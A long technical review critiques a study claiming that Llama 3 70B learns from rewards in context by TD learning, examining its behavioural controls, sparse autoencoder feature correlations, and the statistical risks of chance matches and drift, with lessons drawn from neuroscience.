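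Llama predicted the moves less well when the true rewards were replaced with random rewards of +1 or −1. The paper plots both curves but doesn't summarize the gap with a number. Random rewards also fill the prompt with contradictory information, which could disrupt prediction for reasons other than the loss of the true rewards.

Removing the rewards is a cleaner test. It made no difference while the agents were still exploring. Later, Llama predicted the moves better with the rewards present, but the plotted gain in probability stays within about 0.07. So most of Llama's ability to predict the moves came from the moves and positions alone.

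Swapping the signs of the rewards had a smaller effect than removing them, which is hard to explain if Llama uses Q-learning. Q-values based on the swapped rewards would favour staying away from the goal, but the agent in the record keeps heading for it. If Llama used such values to predict the agent, swapped rewards should hurt its predictions more than missing rewards. The result fits better with Llama using the unusual reward to identify the goal, whatever the reward's sign. The prompt also gives the aim as reaching the goal in as few steps as possible, so Llama may have relied on that instruction instead of the points.

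The third task, the random walk over 15 named points, has no rewards and no actions. Each point has four neighbours, so the best possible predictor is right 25 per cent of the time. Llama averaged 24.3 per cent and reached the 25 per cent maximum after about 100 transitions. It could reach this accuracy just by remembering which names had followed each name.

### The look-up objection

The look-up value comes from a reviewer's suggestion that Llama might just repeat what it did in its best episode so far. Demircan and colleagues put the look-up values through a softmax and fitted its temperature to Llama's choices. In the Two-Step Task, this look-up learner predicted those choices less well than Q-learning did.

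The look-up learner becomes fully confident as soon as it has a best episode, and its confidence never changes after that, whereas a Q-learner's confidence grows gradually. Q-learning could therefore fit better even if Llama relied on the best episode, as long as Llama relied on it more strongly each time the prompt repeated it. A fairer comparison would use a look-up learner whose β rises with the number of repetitions.

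The 7 by 7 grid with random starts distinguished between the two accounts, which the 5 by 5 grid could not do. On the larger grid, Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves, while the look-up learner stayed at about chance. In cells that the agent had visited only on the way from other starts, Llama gave the correct move a considerably higher probability than the look-up learner did. Llama's probability was similar to that of a Q-learning agent that makes occasional random moves.

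This is good evidence against the reviewer's exact proposal, and Demircan and colleagues conclude from it that Llama is "indeed doing TD learning". But the evidence does not establish this, because a simpler strategy would pass the same test. If the agent has visited a cell before, the prompt includes its earlier move from that cell, and once the agent stops exploring, it usually makes the same move there again. A model could therefore find the last mention of the current coordinates and copy the move that followed, without using the rewards. The look-up learner fails because it uses only one episode, whereas this strategy uses all of them. A model that worked out where the goal is and headed towards it would also pass.

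To rule out copying, an investigator could score Llama's choices only in cells the agent has never visited, or just after the agent's best move has changed. An ordinary Q-learning agent has no stored values for a cell it has never visited, so success there would be evidence that Llama uses a map or a sense of direction rather than TD learning. Just after the best move changes, a model that copies would choose the old move, while one that uses Q-learning would choose the new one.

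### How later models learn from rewards in a prompt

Llama 3 70B is an old model, and its results are weak evidence of what later models can do. In the alchemy game, Pan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 elements in 500 trials and GPT-4o discovered 35, against 42 for people. OpenAI's o1, which reasons in text before it answers, discovered 177. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers outperformed people on several decision tasks.

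In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their earlier attempts at a task with a numerical score for each. GPT-4.1 got better at making 24 from four numbers as the attempts accumulated, and models also improved at creative writing and competition mathematics. The gains were smaller without the scores. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models improved from scored attempts at programming problems while hardly depending on the scores, so researchers have to test whether a model uses reward separately for each task.

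Learning models fitted to language models' choices show some consistent habits. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used a two-armed bandit, a task with one state and two actions that pay out with fixed probabilities. GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek each played 200 runs of 100 trials per condition, and almost always began with the first option named. When both options paid out a quarter of the time, the models still settled on one of them. At the lowest sampling temperature, they chose one option at least 80 per cent of the time in at least 90 per cent of runs, and switched after only 3 to 9 per cent of unrewarded trials.

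The fits gave low learning rates, from 0.09 to 0.33, and values of β almost always at the upper limit of 5. Wang and colleagues interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice. A tendency to repeat choices could produce the same estimates, since their learner has no term for it. They list adding one as future work. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers* reports higher learning rates for language models than for people, using a different task and learning model. A fitted learning rate therefore describes a model in a particular task, so the 0.1 that works for Llama is not a property of language models in general.

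The wording of a task can affect a model's choices more than the rewards do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between three actions and changed only the actions' names. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.16, close to the 0.15 of a standard bandit algorithm. When the worst action was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt. Most of the misleading names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing task whose names drew on real-world knowledge. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

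Austin and colleagues also found that negative rewards led to much more exploration than positive ones. Q-learning has no rule that treats the two differently, because adding a constant to every reward in a bandit leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. When an experiment swaps the signs of rewards as a control, the sign itself is therefore likely to affect the model. It also helps to vary the names of actions between runs, since even Left and Right may not be neutral.

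Reasoning in text before each choice removes only some of these differences between models and people. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that this reasoning made the models' choices in a two-armed bandit less random and more like people's. In a four-armed task whose rewards changed over time, the models still did much less deliberate exploration than people.

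*mini-psych-agent* (2026) offers the closest recent parallel to the Two-Step Task. It tests GPT and DeepSeek agents in a two-step game where the goal sometimes reverses. When the goal reversed after a rewarded round, people repeated their first choice 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek repeated it 81 to 99 per cent of the time, as did GPT with most methods of storing its history. A learner that looks ahead would switch once it knew the new goal. A Q-learner would repeat its choice until new rewards had corrected its stored values. A model that repeats itself out of habit would also persist, so distinguishing it from a Q-learner requires following the choices for several rounds after the reversal.

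## Finding sparse autoencoder features that match Q-values

Q-learning fits Llama's choices in the Two-Step Task slightly better than a myopic learner does, but the choices don't rule out several other strategies. For further evidence, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activations, correlated the features with the values and errors of several learning models, and kept the highest correlation in each block.

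### Training the autoencoders

They first rescaled each activation vector h:

h′ = √d × h / L

Here d = 8,192 is the number of entries in each vector, and L is the average length of the vectors in the data. Rescaling makes the average length √8192, or about 90.5, in every block. Each block adds to the residual stream, so vectors can be much longer in late blocks than in early ones. Without rescaling, the same penalty on the code could have very different effects in different blocks.

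Training minimises this loss, where z is the SAE's code for h′ and ĥ is the reconstruction g(z):

‖h′ − ĥ‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + …)²

The second term is the penalty that keeps the code sparse, with β set to 0.00001. If the entries of z add up to 100, the penalty is 0.1, and if they add up to 1,000, it is 10.

The paper mentions no limit on the weights of g. Without one, training can lower the penalty by halving an entry of z and doubling the weights that g applies to it, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. β is then a poor predictor of how sparse the code will be. In their alchemy study, Pan and colleagues multiplied each entry in the penalty by the length of that feature's weight vector, which removes this shortcut.

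With one SAE for each block and task, the study involves 240 of them. The settings differ between tasks.

| | Two-Step Task | Grid world | Graph task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at | "pick" | "go" | the comma after each word |
| Vectors per block | 18,000 | 16,000 | 8,020 |
| Features in each SAE | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Correlation of the best features with the TD error | 0.58 | 0.75 or more | 0.60 |

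Training used shuffled batches of 256 vectors, the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0001, which makes about 2,100 updates for each SAE in the Two-Step Task. Each of these SAEs has about 268 million weights, but its training vectors contain only 147 million numbers, so it could fit peculiarities of the runs it was trained on. Measuring the correlations on runs excluded from training would be safer, but the paper does not describe holding any out.

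### Choosing one feature per block

One reason for using SAEs was to avoid testing thousands of raw coordinates. The SAE code has 16,384 features, more than the number of raw coordinates in a block, but only a few dozen were active. With 30 active features in each of 80 blocks, the search covers 2,400 features, compared with 655,360 raw coordinates.

The exact count is uncertain. The paper calls it the L0 norm, which usually means the number of features active at a single token, but defines it as the number of features whose activation has non-zero variance across the data. If the plotted numbers are averages per token, many more features could be active somewhere in the data, and the search would be larger. Anyone repeating the study should report both numbers.

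The other reason was that language models spread concepts over many coordinates. However, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes found value and TD-error signals in a small subset of raw neurons. Its models were reasoning through problems in text, so the result may not apply to Llama in a small game, but it makes searching the raw coordinates a worthwhile baseline.

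Because an SAE describes each vector with only a few dozen active features, it may discard a quantity that the model uses but that contributes little to the vector's length. The paper doesn't report how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations, so a weak correlation could mean that Llama doesn't encode the quantity or that the SAE dropped it.

The SAEs may also merge quantities that rise and fall together. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that narrow SAEs do this with correlated features. The SAEs here have many features, but one that uses only 30 of them may behave like a narrow one. In the Two-Step Task, the Q-value, the myopic value and the episode number all tend to rise as a run goes on, so a single feature could reflect a mixture of them. That feature might have the highest correlation with Q-values in its block without isolating them.

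The correlation also depends on how the two series are distributed. TD errors can be negative, but SAE features can't. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a feature that matched the positive errors exactly and was zero otherwise would correlate with them at about 0.86. A network might also use one feature for positive errors and another for negative ones, and a search for the single best feature would underestimate how well the two together match the TD errors.

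### Correlations in the two reward tasks

In the Two-Step Task, features that track the myopic value and features that track the Q-value both develop gradually over the blocks. The paper plots the features' correlations with these values as curves, but it doesn't give a number for the best Q-value match or say in the text that Q-values match better than myopic values. The two curves should be fairly close together because the two values differ only at first choices.

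The paper does give a correlation for the TD error, which is 0.58 with the best-matching feature, in block 34. A linear relationship of that strength explains 34 per cent of the variance, so most of the feature's variation comes from something other than this learner's TD error.

Demircan and colleagues also plot the feature beside the TD error for six runs of each version of the game, after rescaling both to the same range. The feature jumps when an unexpected reward or fruit appears. The jumps at unexpected fruit suggest that the feature does not track the myopic error, but they could still reflect surprise. The paper reports no separate correlations for good and bad surprises.

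The matches in the grid world are closer. Four features, each in a different block (40 or later), have correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error, so each accounts for at least 56 per cent of its variance. But the error here is an average over the whole history, which makes high correlations more likely by chance.

The grid world analysis compares Q-values with three alternatives. The myopic value correlates less well with the features than the Q-value does throughout the blocks. Among the errors, the TD error has the highest correlation in most blocks, but not all, and the myopic error also correlates highly.

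The second comparison is with values that a Q-learning agent learns from random rewards. The features also match these values less well than they match the true Q-values. Elapsed time and visit counts can't easily explain this gap, but distance to the goal can, because the random-reward values don't vary with it.

The third, the *look-up value*, correlates less well with the features than the Q-value does in both the 5 by 5 and the 7 by 7 grid, and the gap is larger in the 7 by 7 grid. The comparison slightly favours Q-values, because a look-up value is either 0 or 1 while most features vary continuously. Even if a normally distributed feature were above its average exactly when a 0-or-1 quantity was 1, the correlation between them would be only 0.80.

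None of the published curves shows distance to the goal, elapsed time or how often the agent has taken an action. Action counts would be especially useful to plot, because a language model evidently has count-like quantities available in very early layers. Pan and colleagues used the same approach in the alchemy game, with one SAE per layer and the single most correlated feature. The best match they report, a correlation of 0.73 in layer 2, was with "uncertainty", a score calculated only from the number of trials so far and the number of times the model has used an element.

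### A graph without rewards

TD learning can also learn which states tend to follow one another, even if there are no rewards. The result is the successor representation M, a table of expected future visits:

M(s, s′) = E[1(s₀ = s′) + γ1(s₁ = s′) + γ²1(s₂ = s′) + …, starting in s]

Here s₀ is the current state, s₁ is the next one, and 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. After a move from s to the next state n, the learner updates the whole row for s:

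δ = 1ₛ + γM(n, :) − M(s, :)

M(s, :) ← M(s, :) + αδ

The term 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state. It replaces the reward, so the learner predicts visits the way a Q-learner predicts points.

Demircan and colleagues tested for this with the random walk over 15 named points. The points are grouped into communities of five, and two points in each community connect it to the others. The walk produces prompts such as "cake , horse , gift , horse", and each of the 20 runs has 401 words.

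A competing explanation is that Llama learns only the transition matrix T, by counting how often each point follows another. For a point with no link to another community, T is 0.25 for each of its four neighbours and 0 elsewhere. For the same point, the entries of the fully learned M sum to 100 discounted visits across the whole graph, with about 39 in its own community and 30 in each of the others. Most of the information M adds to T is therefore about the graph's wider layout.

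For each run and each of the 15 points, the study took the highest correlation between any feature and the relevant column of the table, then averaged these values. The average correlation reached 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the transition matrix. The correlations rose gradually and peaked late in the network.

The TD error that trains M reached 0.60, while the alternative, surprise under T, reached only 0.18. Surprise is −ln T(s, s′) for the point that comes next and −ln(1 − T(s, s′)) for every other point.

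A second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gave the same ordering. X contains Llama's representations, with one row for each step, and Y contains the matching rows of M or T:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when steps that are similar in X are also similar in Y. CKA uses the whole representation, so the result does not depend on picking the best of many features.

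The comparison between M and T has a weakness that neither method removes. M counts the current visit, so each point has a large entry for itself, whereas T has a 0 there because the walk never stays in place. A feature that only marked the current word would therefore correlate positively with M, but at about −0.16 with the fully learned T. Such activity would not be surprising, because Llama needs the current word to predict the next one.

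The effect could be large. With a learning rate of 0.05, initial estimates of 0 and about 27 visits to each point, the plain update rule gives a point's own entry a value of about 0.8 by the end of a run, and each neighbour's entry about 0.13. Most of the variation in a column of M then comes from whether the column's word is the current one. A fairer baseline would be the current point plus one step of prediction, 1ₛ + γT(s, :). If M still matched better, the advantage would have to come from predictions more than one step ahead.

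The comparison of TD error with surprise is also uneven, because the study averaged the TD error in this task over the whole history, but the paper describes no averaging of surprise. Surprise at a single step depends on which neighbour the walk visits next. If the study recorded activations before the word for that neighbour appeared, no feature could have predicted which neighbour it would be.

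### Explaining the graph results without TD learning

Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave language models random walks over words arranged in square grids, rings and hexagonal grids. The models' representations of the words came to mirror the layout of the graph. A later blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the square-grid result in Llama 3.1 8B and proposed induction circuits as a simple explanation.

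An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that repeats earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the representation of the word after it, and induction heads use that information to find the word that followed the current one last time. On a random walk, this rule always predicts a legal move.

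Llama 3.1 8B normally gave about 0.90 of its probability to legal moves. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads only reduced it to around 0.85. The map of the grid kept its shape without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads.

To explain the map, the post started with 16 random vectors, one for each word, and added to each vector e the average of its neighbours' vectors:

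ẽ(s) = e(s) + average of e over the neighbours of s

After this single step, a two-dimensional projection of the vectors showed the grid clearly. In matrix form the step is (I + T)e, where I stands for the current point. The fully learned successor representation is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

so one round of mixing produces its first two terms, apart from the factor of 0.99. A model that merely copied each word into the next word's representation would then look more like M than like T, with no TD error involved. This is a serious alternative explanation of the 0.62 against 0.49.

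This explanation is incomplete. The post acknowledges that previous-token heads work from the beginning of the prompt, while the map only becomes clear after many words. In the Demircan prompts, commas separate the words, so the heads would have to copy from before the comma. It also isn't obvious how mixing random vectors would produce the general marker for points connecting two communities that the linear classifier found in runs with new names.

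In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both graphs' layouts at once, in separate subspaces. Copying local transitions would not easily explain this on its own. They favour an account in which induction circuits copy transitions while the model also infers the graph's structure.

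However, a model may make little use of such a map. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that representations match a graph more closely as the context grows, although in some combinations of model and graph they form early and then degrade. As its title indicates, models struggle to use these representations, so decoding a graph's layout is weak evidence that the model plans with it.

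*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers a better control for these experiments. Its prompts come from hidden Markov models, which produce symbols according to a state that the reader can't see. The study uses probes to predict an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state, and compares the results with a model that tracks only the probabilities of the next symbol. In one process, the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so any apparent advantage for beliefs would reveal a flaw in the method. The study finds no such advantage. A graph on which M and T were equally easy to decode would provide the same check for the successor representation.

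### Gemma and Qwen

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses with Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. In the grid world, both models learned to predict the agent's moves, and their SAE features matched Q-values and TD errors better than the alternatives. In the graph task, both came to represent the community structure and matched the successor representation well. In the Two-Step Task, the correlations with values and errors were similar to Llama's, although both models played worse.

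The correlations are unlikely to be a quirk of Llama, because the same search found similar ones in models that three developers trained separately. The same result could also mean that the search succeeds too easily. If features match Q-values just as well in a model that plays worse, they may reflect something that any competent model would track from the prompt, such as the last score, the number of episodes or which choice comes next.

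Another possible explanation is that Gemma and Qwen estimate values but use them poorly. Llama 3 8B could help separate these explanations because it performed at about chance on the Two-Step Task, but the study excluded it before training any SAEs. If its features matched Q-values as well as those of the 70B model, a match would be weak evidence that a model can solve the task. Comparing runs of the 70B model would also help, because a feature that guides choices should match Q-values more closely in the runs where the model found the best policy. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

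### One SAE per task, or one for all text

Demircan and colleagues list their task-specific SAEs as a limitation, because these SAEs can't identify reinforcement-learning variables in arbitrary tasks. The training data are also a problem, because every vector in the Two-Step Task comes from the same word in nearly the same prompt. The vectors differ mainly in the current state, the history of choices and points, and the episode number. An SAE that has to reconstruct these differences with a few dozen features will almost inevitably learn features related to the game. The changes in reward and transition, with their large TD errors, make this even more likely.

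The SAE's features are still computed from Llama's activations, so the activations must contain the information. But the SAE may have learned a direction that fits this game and has no special role in Llama. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, would be a useful baseline. If one of the first 30 components matched Q-values as well as the best SAE feature, the match would mainly reflect how much the game's variables vary across the data.

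Separate SAEs also make it hard to tell whether Llama uses the same TD signal in different tasks. The best match in the Two-Step Task was in block 34, the chosen grid-world features came from block 40 onwards, and the best match in the graph task was in block 64. An investigator could check whether activity along the direction that a TD feature adds to the residual stream in one task tracks TD errors in another, but the paper reports no such test.

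An SAE trained on varied text would avoid some of these problems. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes one such SAE for Llama 3's residual stream at layer 19. If a feature from such an SAE tracked Q-values in the Two-Step Task, training the SAE on the game could not have produced it. One could also check whether the other texts that activate the feature involve expected success or merely lists of numbered episodes.

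General SAEs might also miss Q-values because, in the games, a Q-value summarises events spread over hundreds of words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs often recover only features that are noisy, very local or specific to one token. However, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that ordinary SAE features do persist across natural documents, even though the SAEs are not trained for persistence. Earlier feature activations also helped to correct the SAE's reconstruction of later tokens, but they helped less as the distance grew. Failing to find Q-values with a standard SAE would therefore be hard to interpret, but finding them would be stronger evidence than a match from an SAE trained on the game.

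As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Q-value search on newer models or with a general-purpose SAE. The closest successor, the alchemy study, also trained its SAEs on its own task. Gemma would be a convenient place to start because Gemma Scope already provides public SAEs for the Gemma 2 family, and the task-specific correlations in Gemma-2-27B are available for comparison.

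## Testing the correlations against chance and drift

The features that Demircan and colleagues selected correlate with the TD error at 0.58 in the Two-Step Task and at 0.75 or more in the grid world. Judging these numbers requires knowing how high a correlation the same search would reach in a network that doesn't represent value. The search keeps the best of many features, which favours chance matches. Q-values and activations also change gradually over a run, so they can rise together for unrelated reasons. An SAE may also produce meaningful-looking features from almost any activations.

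### The best of many features

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with Q-values. Over n independent points, its correlation with them will still typically differ from 0 by about 1/√n. An investigator who computes M such correlations and keeps the largest can expect roughly

√(2 ln M / n)

The formula slightly overestimates the average largest correlation. For 30 features and 60 points, it gives 0.34, while the true average is about 0.26.

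| Independent points | 30 features | 2,400 features | 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 401 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 18,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For the Two-Step Task, the first row represents a single run and the last row represents all the runs pooled. The columns represent one SAE's active features, the active features of all 80 blocks, and one SAE's full code. The number of independent points affects the expected maximum much more than the number of features does. Going from 60 points to 18,000 lowers it by a factor of 17, while going from 30 features to 16,384 raises it by a factor of 1.7.

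Neighbouring points in a run usually resemble each other, so a correlation computed from n points is only about as reliable as one computed from a smaller number of independent points. That number is about n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the correlations between each value and the next in the two series. For 60 points, it is about 20 when a and b are both 0.7, and about 6 when both are 0.9.

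The highest correlation also depends on whether the investigator pools the runs before looking for the best feature. In the graph task, Demircan and colleagues averaged the highest correlations from separate runs, so the best feature could differ between runs. If a run's 401 points were independent, chance would produce maximum correlations of about 0.13 to 0.22, far below the 0.62 for the successor representation. For the TD error, averaging over the whole history may make the 401 points equivalent to many fewer independent ones.

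For the Two-Step Task, Demircan and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the runs. They probably did, because they chose a single feature in block 34, plotted it for several runs and then used it in their interventions. If they pooled the runs, luck is a poor explanation of the 0.58 correlation. Even if each run counted as only one independent point, the maximum correlation expected by chance across 100 runs would be 0.26 for 30 features and 0.44 for 16,384. If they instead searched each run separately and averaged the maxima, luck could explain much more. If a run's 60 points counted as 20 independent ones and 30 features were active, the formula would give an expected maximum of 0.58, although the true average would be about 0.45.

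An investigator can avoid the problem by using half of the runs to choose the feature and reporting its correlation on the other half. Only one feature is then tested, so M is 1. The SAE's training data should exclude the second half too.

### Action-value neurons in the striatum

Neither pooling nor held-out runs protect against a trend that every run shares. Neuroscientists have long argued about slow trends in the striatum, a brain region important for learning from reward. Many studies had reported striatal neurons whose firing follows the value of one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that each of these studies was open to at least one of two errors.

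Researchers usually fit a Q-learning model to an animal's choices to estimate the values of two actions, Q₁ and Q₂, on every trial. They then regress each neuron's spike count on both estimates and classify the cell as an action-value neuron if exactly one estimate has a significant coefficient. With a 5 per cent threshold for each estimate, slightly less than 10 per cent of neurons unrelated to either value should meet this criterion by chance.

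Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tried the method on a simulated learner that went through four blocks of trials with different reward probabilities. They first simulated neurons whose firing depended on one of the two action values, and the method identified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons. They then simulated neurons whose firing rate drifted in a random walk unrelated to the task, and the method also classified 42 per cent of these as action-value neurons.

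Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein got similar results when they paired real recordings with values from the simulated learner, which had no connection to the animals. The method classified 36 per cent of cells from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, along with 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43 per cent from rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

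The errors arise because the significance threshold is calculated as if trials were independent. Two series that both drift slowly will often rise or fall together for long stretches by chance. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall. For random walks, it should even grow with the number of trials, because smaller correlations then count as significant.

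Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from other sessions. A neuron that represents value should match the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. In simulations, this test identified 29 per cent of the true action-value neurons and misclassified about 10 per cent of random-walk neurons, the rate expected by chance. They then applied it to 214 basal ganglia neurons from an earlier study. With a significance threshold of 1 per cent for each action value, the standard regression had classified 32 per cent of these as action-value neurons. The new test classified 3.6 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

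### Confusing values with choice probabilities

The other error can occur without drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without estimating values. They gave it neurons whose firing followed that probability, and the standard method classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. The choice probability rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, so these neurons correlate with both. But the spike counts are noisy, so often only one of the two correlations reaches significance, and the method then classifies the neuron as representing that action's value.

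This error is a particular risk with language models. At the word "pick", Llama has to produce a probability for each action, so its activations must contain those probabilities by the last block, whether or not it has estimated any values. A feature that tracks the probability of Left will tend to correlate with the Q-value of Left.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein distinguish action-value neurons from choice-probability neurons using the sum of the values. If Q₁ and Q₂ have equal variance, Q₁ + Q₂ is uncorrelated with Q₁ − Q₂. A neuron that encodes one action's value should correlate with both the sum and the difference, while one that encodes the choice probability should correlate only with the difference. They tested this with four coloured cues that appeared in random order, each with its own reward probabilities. When they required both correlations, they correctly identified 32 per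 cent of simulated action-value neurons and misidentified 5 per cent of choice-probability neurons and 0.2 per cent of random-walk neurons as encoding action value.

The same test would work for an SAE feature that matches the Q-value of Left at the first choice, provided the game's rewards made the two actions' values vary equally across runs. But a network might well store the difference between the values instead of each value, and a feature for the difference would fail this test even if the network had computed the difference from Q-values.

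### The reply and the remedies

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats and eight brain areas. The rats had chosen between two sides of a maze for water, and the reward probabilities changed between blocks of trials. Shin and colleagues first simulated neurons whose firing was unrelated to action values but as correlated from trial to trial as that of the real neurons. An ordinary regression classified just over 10 per cent of the simulated neurons as action-value neurons, although the criterion allowed a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Drift was therefore a problem in their data too, but a smaller one than the random walks had suggested.

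They then tried four stricter tests, all of which brought the false positives down to about 5 per cent:

- *Session permutation* is the comparison with other sessions that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had proposed.
- *Pseudosessions* replace the animal's values with those of simulated learners that go through the same blocks.
- *Phase randomisation* scrambles the timing of a neuron's slow and fast fluctuations but keeps their strength. Shin and colleagues used two versions of it.

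In the real recordings, tests using pseudosessions and both versions of phase randomisation found significant action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation generally found fewer neurons with these signals, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better side changed at the start of each block, and blocks had similar lengths in every session. Values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposition, so the activity of a real action-value neuron could correlate with another session's values almost as strongly as with those from its own session. Shin and colleagues also found that many neurons responded to a mixture of individual values, their sum and their difference, and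 they doubt that neurons fall into separate types.

Both groups accept that the ordinary regression finds too many action-value neurons. They disagree about how many remain after a proper correction, partly because they assume different kinds of drift, which affects how well a correction works. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that adding a neuron's earlier spike counts to the regression still left too many false positives. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, a similar correction was enough. Their simulated neurons gradually returned to an average firing rate, which a random walk does not do.

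Harris (2020) compared several methods on simulated drifting signals in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, and pseudosessions performed best. To make pseudosessions, the experimenter generates new versions of a variable by the same random rule and tests how strongly they correlate with the original recording. This works only for variables that the experimenter generates at random, as the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter explains. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses pseudosessions to test for signals about which side a stimulus appeared on. Session permutation can be used for variables that the animal produces, such as its movements.

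### Drift in a language model's prompt

Llama's activations can drift too, because the prompt keeps growing. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) measured how activations change over ordinary text in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The vectors of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation vector. Most of this overlap reflects real similarity, because 500 random directions would account for only about 12 per cent in this Llama model and 22 per cent in Gemma. The relationship between neighbouring vectors also changed with their position in the text.

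Drift is harder to average out in prompts than in neurons. Unrelated neurons drift up in some sessions and down in others, so their accidental correlations tend to cancel out over many sessions. But a feature that follows prompt length rises in every run. If learning also raises the Q-values in every run, adding more runs only makes the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise.

On the other hand, the investigator knows exactly how far each prompt has progressed, so she can adjust for it. A partial correlation measures how closely x and y are related after removing the part that a third variable, t, predicts in each:

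(r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

In the worked example of Q-learning, the estimate for Right at the apple correlates with the episode number at 0.93. Suppose a feature correlates with this estimate at 0.60. If the feature correlates with the episode number at 0.65, the partial correlation is about −0.02, so the match is no better than a shared trend would produce. If it correlates with the episode number at only 0.30, the partial correlation is about 0.92.

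This formula removes only a straight-line trend, but learning curves bend. With 100 runs of equal length, the investigator can average the Q-value and the activation at each position in the prompt, then subtract these averages from every run. She can then check whether the feature is higher than average in the runs where the Q-value is higher than average. She should also adjust for the last reward, because a feature that only reflects that reward will rise as the player improves.

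Session permutation is easy to adapt. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* adds up the correlations from all sessions and compares the total with totals from 1,000 random reassignments of behaviour to neural activity. The researchers had to cut the sessions to equal length, but every run of the Two-Step Task already has 60 points. To allow for selection as well, the investigator can repeat the whole search for the best feature after each reassignment and keep the maximum. The test then accounts for the number of features and for the overlap among many of them.

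Shin and colleagues' objection also applies here. If every run has the same rewards and layout, the Q-values change in much the same way in each run, and those from another run will match a genuine value feature nearly as well as those from its own run. Varying the rewards and layout between runs makes the test more sensitive. It also makes pseudosessions possible, provided the investigator writes the player's actions in advance so that they don't depend on the rewards. She can then redraw the rewards many times, recalculate the Q-values for the same actions, and see how often the recalculated values match the activations as well as the real ones do.

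The random-reward comparison in the grid world comes close to this, and it is the Demircan study's best evidence that drift alone doesn't explain the correlations. But the random-reward values don't steadily approach a solution as the original values do, so a feature that tracks general progress through the task could still correlate better with the original values than with the random-reward ones.

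An investigator could also interleave episodes from four games with different fruits and rewards, in random order within one prompt, much like the coloured cues of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein. Once Llama had learned all four games, the correct Q-value would jump from episode to episode while the prompt grew steadily. The investigator should then compare the features with each game's true Q-values, because a learner's estimated Q-values would still contain a slow trend.

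### Random weights and unstable features

Researchers often check SAE features with automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, such metrics don't distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares SAEs with random baselines.

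An untrained transformer could plausibly produce features that correlate with Q-values. With small random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the vector at "pick" contains roughly an average of the whole prompt. As a player improves, high scores fill more of the prompt, so this average shifts steadily in one direction while the player's Q-values rise over the same episodes.

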